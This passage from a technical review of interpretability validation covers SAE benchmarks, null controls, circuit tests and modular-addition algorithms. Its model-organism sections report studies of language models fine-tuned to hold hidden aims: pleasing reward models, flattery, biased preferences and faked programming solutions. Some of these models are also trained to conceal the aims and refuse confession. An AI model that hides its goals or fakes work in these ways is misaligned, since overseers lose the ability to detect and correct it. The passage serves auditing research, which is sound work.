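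This helps when features overlap. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.8, 0.6). The reading along A is 0.8 if only B is present at strength 1, but also if only A is present at strength 0.8. BeFOND can use the evidence for B to lower its estimate of A, which is called explaining away. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, for a standard model of overlapping features that are either present or absent, no encoder that uses only one weighted sum per feature can always give the correct probability that the feature is present.

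BeFOND also rescales the corrections to each feature's learned direction to compensate for rarity. In ordinary training, the SAE has 20,000 times fewer chances to correct the direction of a feature that appears 20,000 times less often than another.

On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered the features better than standard SAEs, and its lead grew as the features overlapped more. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, it beat every SAE it was compared with at detecting concepts and editing one fact without disturbing others. With 524,000 latents, it detected concepts as well as published SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion.

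BeFOND improved results on both planted features and a language model, but it is only one method, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that succeeds on both. The language-model improvement is also only as reliable as the scores used to measure it. Still, the result complicates Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion that more expressive encoding tends to exploit accidental overlaps. Matching pursuit seems to do this, but BeFOND's step-by-step procedure improved recovery.

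### Testing the scores on planted features

SAEBench is the standard collection of scores for SAEs trained on language models. Since a language model's true features are unknown, the scores measure only indirectly how well an SAE recovers them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested some of these scores using SynthSAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on its artificial activations, computed how well each recovered the true features, and checked whether the indirect scores ranked the SAEs in the same order. The comparison also included a perfect SAE, whose directions were the 4,096 most common true features and whose latents had exactly the right values.

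One of the scores, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the tester trains it to recognise doctors using texts in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it can succeed by detecting gender. The tester then finds the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and measures how much of the bias disappears. A good SAE should represent gender with a few latents that the tester can remove without losing information about profession.

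With the usual setting of 10 removed latents, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Removing more latents made SCR a less reliable measure of SAE quality. Its rank correlation with the true quality of the trained SAEs, where +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was +0.65 with 10 latents removed and −0.64 with 500 removed, so at 500 better SAEs generally got lower scores.

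The number of removed latents may explain part of this. If a perfect SAE represents gender with one latent, a tester who removes ten also removes nine that represent something else. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents would not lose any unrelated ones. Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

Chanin then changed the artificial data. SCR's correlation with true quality was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features appeared half as often, and −0.10 when they appeared one and a half times as often. A tester who had used only the first variant would have considered SCR excellent.

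These figures are imprecise because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. With five SAEs, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and a score unrelated to quality would often give a correlation of 0.5 or -0.5. Including the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones gives a narrower range, from +0.64 to +0.13. The misranking of the perfect SAE and the reversal with 500 removed latents are stronger evidence against SCR, because they come from the full set of 35 SAEs and three sets of tasks.

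Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the few latents that best separate two kinds of activation, did better. For features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn, its scores correlated with the match between true and learned directions at +0.48 to +0.87. But the scores hit a ceiling with 16 latents, when nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy even though the average cosine similarity of the matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

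Artificial activations can't test scores that need text a language model can describe or facts it can state. Automated description measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. Fact editing tests whether one attribute of something, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language its people speak. Chanin tested these scores by damaging a real SAE. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Another had random weights and a threshold that let the same number of latents fire.

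| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Sparse probing | Automated description | Fact editing | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Trained, decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling gave every latent the wrong direction, but the scores for sparse probing and automated description barely changed because they use only the encoder. SCR, which had failed on planted features, dropped to zero. Both SCR and fact editing detected a serious fault that sparse probing could not. A high sparse probing score is fair evidence that the latents respond to the right things, but it doesn't measure whether their directions are right.

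The random SAE provides a baseline for the scores. Without it, someone might take a sparse probing score of 0.744 as evidence that the SAE had learned something useful.

### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

The random SAE is a null control, an object that lacks the structure a method is supposed to find. Researchers can also randomise the language model and train a normal SAE on its activations. The randomised model has learned nothing, so the SAE can't find learned features in it.

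*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the models' weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether it could use a description to tell which words had made the latent fire.

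In the largest model, the description scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In smaller models, the scores for random weights were somewhat lower. The test can give low scores. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the descriptions of the resulting latents did little better than chance.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "bank", and a language model can easily describe that latent. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes those directions, but the result is still a sum of a few. As with the film reviews in untrained BERT, the structure comes from the text, so even an accurate description of a latent isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

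Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's firing was spread over different words, and this did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features, whereas in random models they still mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average description score can't establish that SAEs find more in trained models, which leaves open the possibility that they do.

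### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and limited what the SAE could learn. They trained each SAE normally, then trained three restricted versions. In one, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. The "soft-frozen" version started with random directions, and training had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

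The table shows the results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for automated description, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their restricted SAEs match trained ones, so these scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

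"Match" is a little strong, because no single restricted version comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. The best one for probing has fixed directions and does badly at editing, while the best one for editing is soft-frozen and does worse at probing. Across two layers of Gemma, one layer of Llama 3 8B and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs had significantly higher probing or editing scores in 41 of 60 comparisons. But the gaps are often small, which is a serious problem for anyone using these scores to choose between two similar designs.

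The soft-frozen SAE could have learned a good deal about the true features. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at a right angle to a true feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. For comparison, ordinary trained SAEs averaged between 0.56 and 0.79 on SynthSAEBench.

Korznikov and colleagues addressed much of this objection by testing tighter limits. When each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its random starting point, a direction that started at a right angle to a feature could reach a similarity of only 0.31 with that feature. Probing fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, not far below the trained SAE's 0.72 on both. An SAE can therefore score well at editing facts when its directions are mostly random. The result doesn't mean that training is unnecessary, because the encoder was still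 free to learn.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained restricted versions of TopK, the design that had recovered 99.9% of the planted features. On Gemma, these versions again scored about as well as the fully trained one. The researchers infer that TopK's lead on planted features was an artefact of the simplified data. But they also argue that these scores don't establish whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, the scores don't establish that TopK failed to find them in Gemma either, and whether its success on planted features carries over to Gemma remains untested.

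## What can be learned from behaviours planted in large language models?

InterpBench's networks are tiny, and the artificial activations that researchers use to test SAEs don't come from a network. To get closer to real use, some researchers plant the answer in a large language model. They fine-tune a finished model (train it further) until it has a hidden behaviour or aim, then challenge investigators who don't know what it is to find it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

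### A known behaviour with an unknown mechanism

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each question lists ten facts, such as whether logging is on and how risky a request is. A rule might be to answer yes only if logging is off and the risk is above 70. They kept a model only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time, so they know what determines the answers, but they do not claim to know how the network represents the rule.

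As with XOR, different calculations could produce the same answers. A network might check the logging first, for example, or score one point for each condition and answer yes if the total is two. In a compiled or semi-synthetic transformer, the tester chooses the calculation, but here fine-tuning determines it and nobody records which one results. The tester can therefore check an investigator's description of the rule but not a description of the calculation.

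An investigator can also find a planted behaviour without looking inside the model, for instance by asking the model the right question. A successful search is therefore evidence that a tool helps only if investigators do better with the tool than without it.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams studied a model that aimed to please reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. Further training had taught the model to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams did so by inspecting active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, though SAEs were only one of several techniques in the game.

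This shows that an SAE can help people find a hidden aim in a language model. Four teams using several techniques are too few to measure how much it helps, and a team cannot repeat the test blind once it knows the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing the teams with an AI agent that can start afresh any number of times. A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, and the results come from one model with one hidden aim.

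### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench covers more behaviours, 14 in all, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B and two to train the model to conceal it, which produced 56 models.

One way of planting a behaviour was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other, inspired by the Marks game, was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that had the behaviour, and then tell the model it was PRISM-4. These probably produce different mechanisms, since the first uses examples of the behaviour and the second uses descriptions of it. An investigator gets the same credit for naming the behaviour in either model.

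Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models initially confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. They then trained some models on examples of not confessing, and others on those examples plus confessions marked as bad. Training on both cut the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

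| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the target continue raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Letting the target write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. None of the three best tools uses the network's internals.

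Steering does, because it adds a chosen direction to the target's activations. The other four internal tools were a second kind of steering, SAEs, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into tokens as if it came from the last layer. Whether the five tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

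| Planted through | Concealment training | Average change with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of not confessing | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | The same, plus confessions marked as bad | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | The same, plus confessions marked as bad | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. On the easiest models, in the top row, it lowered the agent's result by 11 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

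SAEs did help with particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Among the easiest models, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and regulation. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the batch tools to 15.

### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

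Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They gave a language model all of a tool's output at once and asked for ten guesses. They also had a judge that was given the answer look for strong evidence in individual outputs. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the one-at-a-time version of text continuation, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted it. For example, a model steered towards honesty often admits to faults it doesn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. The agent also missed good clues. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

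A poor result on AuditBench can therefore be due to the agent. Newer models are much more capable than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

The Pando experiments get closer to measuring the tools themselves. Zhong and colleagues gave a language model ten random questions with the target's answers, plus one tool's output for those questions. The model had to work out the target's rule, and a second language model used that version of the rule to predict the target's answers to further questions. To control what the targets revealed in words, the researchers trained some to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

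| Evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the target's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

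When the target model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any internal tool. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, helped consistently.

The researchers then checked what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% at most for the logit lens and the SAE methods. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact it was, so they reflected the question more than the decision. These results are better evidence against the logit lens and the SAE methods than a low success rate, because they don't depend on how well a language model used the tools' output.

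There are two reasons for caution. First, both Pando and AuditBench used SAEs from the unmodified models, so the SAEs' dictionaries may have no direction for whatever fine-tuning added. Second, Pando's questions were random. An investigator who could choose the questions could change one fact at a time and see directly what a gradient only estimates, so the gradient's advantage might shrink in an ordinary investigation.

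### Traces on unrelated text

The main objection to these tests is that fine-tuning on a narrow subject may make the secret too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 33 fine-tuned models and ran each one, along with its original, on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged

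δ = fine-tuned activation − original activation

at a middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, so one might expect δ to contain little about it.

They inserted δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat words and looked at which words came out. They also added δ to the model's activations while it wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data made up only of number sequences. With the first method, its δ produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the second, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

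An agent that saw these results and could ask five questions identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that did not see them did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict all of them slightly better by always making baking-related words more likely, and training includes no other text on which this bias would make predictions worse. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ with the original model's value. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried and, as the explanation implies, improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

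Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left faint traces or none. A tool could therefore succeed on planted behaviours by picking up a trace that a normally trained model wouldn't have. AuditBench's SAE result may be an example. The SAE found the regulation features while the model processed 50 generic prompts, such as a question about its goals, and a trace of narrow training could well appear on such prompts.

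### Making planted behaviours harder to read

Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the training data. One such text for every ten documents about the planted facts was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade was too low to show that they had found even the general subject. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially a small Llama model. They still recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

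A weaker behaviour could be harder to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues compared models that showed a behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training recipes. Mixing in unrelated data made activation oracles much less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made them much more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. This suggests weaker behaviour explains part of the earlier improvement, although the two studies also used different tools and recipes.

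Other changes to the training had clearer effects. Building a quirk into the developer's own post-training data, instead of adding it afterwards, usually produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. Training a fresh model on a quirky model's answers also made the quirk harder to detect. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in these copies. The researchers suggest that the copies learn the quirk from a model's ordinary style of writing and so avoid the unnatural style of the original training data. They also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main results because they gave so little valid signal.

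These results make it hard to interpret a success rate from models trained with a single recipe. AuditBench's document-trained models, for example, are easier to audit than its conversation-trained ones. The two groups' training data differ in format, amount and the share that was ordinary, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

Fine-tuning can also make a test too hard by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of Pando's models with preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to each question. The new versions kept more of Gemma's general ability. The logit lens's results tended to improve most where that ability recovered most. Its poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damaged models, though the evidence is only a correlation.

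Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against routinely mixing in chat data. They planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and found almost no readable traces in δ even without mixing. Narrow fine-tuning evidently doesn't always leave the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found. Mixing made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the bullet points common in the chat data.

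They instead recommend moving the weights part of the way back:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

With q at 0.8, one model showed its planted bias as often as before, while its medical accuracy and written reasoning moved closer to the original model's. Preserving more of the original model's abilities doesn't consistently make a planted bias easier or harder to detect. A tool similar to the logit lens detected more of the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy, but less of a gender bias in models with better chat ability.

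### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested activation oracles, SAEs and natural language autoencoders (which describe activations in words) on behaviours that had arisen without planting. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it did so in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

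An agent read a conversation like this one, together with a proposed change to the prompt, and predicted whether the change would alter the behaviour. The researchers had already made each change and sampled new answers, so they could check the predictions. None of the three tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers replaced the agent's model and spent a night optimising the prompts. Some of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with the tools is unlikely to explain the result.

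Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier successes to a difference in what an investigator has to find. A planted quirk often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so the investigator has to recognise it as the cause. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Natural language autoencoders stated the connection for 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

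The agent had to judge a proposed cause, while an auditor in AuditBench has to think of one, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting ideas, so Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested an explanation, including one in which a model planned its rhyme before writing the line. Claude Opus could guess all four explanations from a description of the behaviour alone, but the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.

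## How can an interpretation of a trained network be validated?

No one knows the correct explanation of a naturally trained network, so researchers can't check an interpretation against it. Engineers have the same problem with the real world, so once they have verified a program, they compare its predictions with observations. Researchers can test an interpretation in a similar way by using it to predict what will happen when they change the network's activations, then making the change and observing the result.

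### Five requirements

Suppose the heated rod is part of an oven, and an engineer wants to use the simulation to predict whether the rod's outer end will stay below 50 °C. The engineer compares the predicted temperature at that end with thermometer readings that were not used to choose the equation or its parameters, and estimates the errors in both. The engineer also states the simulation's range of application, such as oven temperatures up to 250 °C.

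| Simulation | Claim about a trained network |
|---|---|
| A stated use | What someone will do with the explanation, such as predict mistakes or repair them |
| A measured quantity | A number that the explanation predicts and that matters for the use |
| Data not used in building the model | Prompts and interventions that played no part in finding the explanation |
| An error estimate | Uncertainty from the sample of prompts and from choices such as the type of ablation |
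| A declared range of application | The model, the task and the kinds of prompt, with tests near the edge of the range |

In a hypothetical example, an assistant reads messages like "The meeting moved from Tuesday to Friday" and records the new day, but sometimes it records the old one. A researcher proposes that one attention head marks the day that follows the word "to" and a later head copies the marked day into the answer.

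The developers' stated use is to repair the mistakes by making the first head's output 50% stronger. The test should measure the margin, which is the logit of the new day minus that of the old day. The researcher calculates from the proposed circuit that the change will add 2 to the margin. The change should therefore correct the network's answer to every message in which the old day leads by less than 2.

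For the test, the developers collect 200 new messages that the assistant misreads. The researcher, who has never strengthened the head before, first writes down which 160 messages the change will correct and which 40 will stay wrong. The change corrects 125 of the 160 and 5 of the 40, so the prediction is right for 160 of the 200 messages, or 80%, with a sampling-error range of about 74% to 86%. Guessing that the change would correct every message would have been right 65% of the time, so the circuit helps the researcher predict the results.

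The researcher says the claim covers English messages in which the day changes once. To test the edge of this range, the developers try messages in which a meeting moves twice. The repair corrects only 10 of 100, so they know not to rely on it for such messages. They also have to check that strengthening the head doesn't make the assistant worse at other tasks.

A different mechanism that also added 2 to the margin would have passed the same test. To learn how the model reads dates, a scientist would need further experiments in which the two mechanisms produce different results.

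### Predicting what nobody has tried

A prediction is better evidence if the researcher couldn't have adjusted the explanation to fit the result. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then test it blind on networks they have not studied. They would then intervene on the proposed mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and finally check whether the claim holds outside the original conditions.

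Barez and colleagues describe a successful prediction from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Varma and others explained this in 2023 as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their explanation implied that some networks should fall back to memorising and others generalise only partly, and experiments then produced both behaviours.

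Researchers also need to know how precisely they have measured an effect. If each intervention gets a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires 738 random interventions to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This assumes that researchers fix the number in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times less work. In cases including the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, the intervals showed that the data didn't support some apparent differences between methods.

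Such an interval accounts only for sampling error within the chosen set of interventions. If a researcher only replaces activations with averages, more trials won't show what resampling them would do. *Position* (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that they made causal claims without fully stating the assumptions needed to identify a cause.

### Testing circuits against chance

A circuit can get a good score and still leave out part of the mechanism or include parts that do nothing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

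- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
- *Independence*: with the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They tried these on two networks compiled with Tracr and on four circuits that people had found in trained transformers. In the table's repetition task, the network has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

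| Test | Both compiled networks | Repetition | Documentation | Names | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the year circuit and about a fifth of the edges of the name circuit without making either less faithful. Neither circuit is arbitrary, though, because both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

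The equivalence test depends on how often the circuit performs worse than the model, not on how much worse it performs. A circuit that is worse by 0.01 on every prompt therefore fails, while one that is far better on half the prompts and far worse on the other half passes. A circuit also passes the first two tests unless the data show a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

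The failures could mean that trained models don't have neat circuits, or only that people had not found the right ones. The tests can't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that a compiled network is a poor guide to how cleanly a published circuit will separate from the rest of a trained model.

### Is the circuit particular to its task?

The developers in the invented example need a head that specifically handles changes of day. If the head does something that every task requires, strengthening it could have effects throughout the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

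For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of its examples. They then measured two properties. *Consistency* is the share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit. *Specificity* compares two drops in accuracy on the same task:

specificity gap = drop from ablating its own circuit − average drop from ablating other tasks' circuits

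They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. These are the results for attribution patching with integrated gradients:

| Components | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were stable from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons varied so much between examples that the circuit described little of what happened on any one example. Circuits built from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like the neuron circuits.

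Low specificity may reflect the model rather than a fault in the method. Li and Subramani point out that a model may use the same general machinery for many tasks. If so, it is misleading to call most of what the method returns a circuit for addition, for example. Yet addition was the one task with a clearly separate part. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

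A second result is harder to explain by shared machinery. Li and Subramani also extracted circuits with relevance patching, and scored the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

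### Does the explanation beat a simple alternative?

A correct explanation should help with some task, and researchers can measure that help without knowing the true mechanism, but they need a strong baseline for comparison. In the invented example, adding "use the new day" to the prompt might correct 150 of the 200 messages, compared with 130 for the stronger head. The developers then wouldn't need the circuit to correct the messages, although it could still be right.

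In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs this way on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained classifiers on the latents of published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly.

An SAE classifier will win on some of 113 datasets by luck, so counting its wins would be misleading. The researchers instead imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data and applies it to new test data. They asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test result. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no overall improvement when training examples were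 scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

The readable latents did help the researchers find out why. A classifier meant to detect the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved the result on translated text. But in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a commentary on the project, the researchers describe being repeatedly fooled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

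Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes trained on the activations. Partly for this reason, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

These are good reasons not to use the SAEs of that time as classifiers. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real features, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept the researcher already has in mind, while an SAE might reveal something unexpected. A probe can also succeed without explaining anything about how the model works.

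### One sum, several explanations

Some naturally trained networks are simple enough for researchers to reconstruct most of the algorithm they learned. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a dial with 113 numbers.

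They concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. It does this at five speeds, or frequencies, and scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where wₖ is a multiple of 2π/113 and αₖ is the weight of that frequency. Every cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. At any single frequency, some wrong answer also gets 0.998, but it's a different wrong answer each time, so adding the frequencies separates the right one from the rest.

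Few explanations of a network have as much support as the one by Nanda and colleagues, who had several kinds of evidence. The weights and activations were periodic, and a periodic formula explained 95% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described a second algorithm in similar networks. They called the first one the Clock. In the second, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5, and both pairs add up to 6. The direction of the midpoint therefore reveals the sum. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although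 the sums differ. The Pizza's scores contain an extra factor for this:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

After the researchers isolated a single circle in a network with constant attention weights, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%. As predicted, accuracy fell to zero for numbers certain distances apart. Someone who knew only about the Clock could easily have concluded from the 75% that the explanation was right but incomplete.

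*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes how different the algorithms are, treating both as versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the sets. In an exact version of this strategy, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

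In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, including one labelled as a Clock. If this network added angles before the MLP, the inputs to its neurons should trace a ring. Instead, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, and looked almost identical to those of the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

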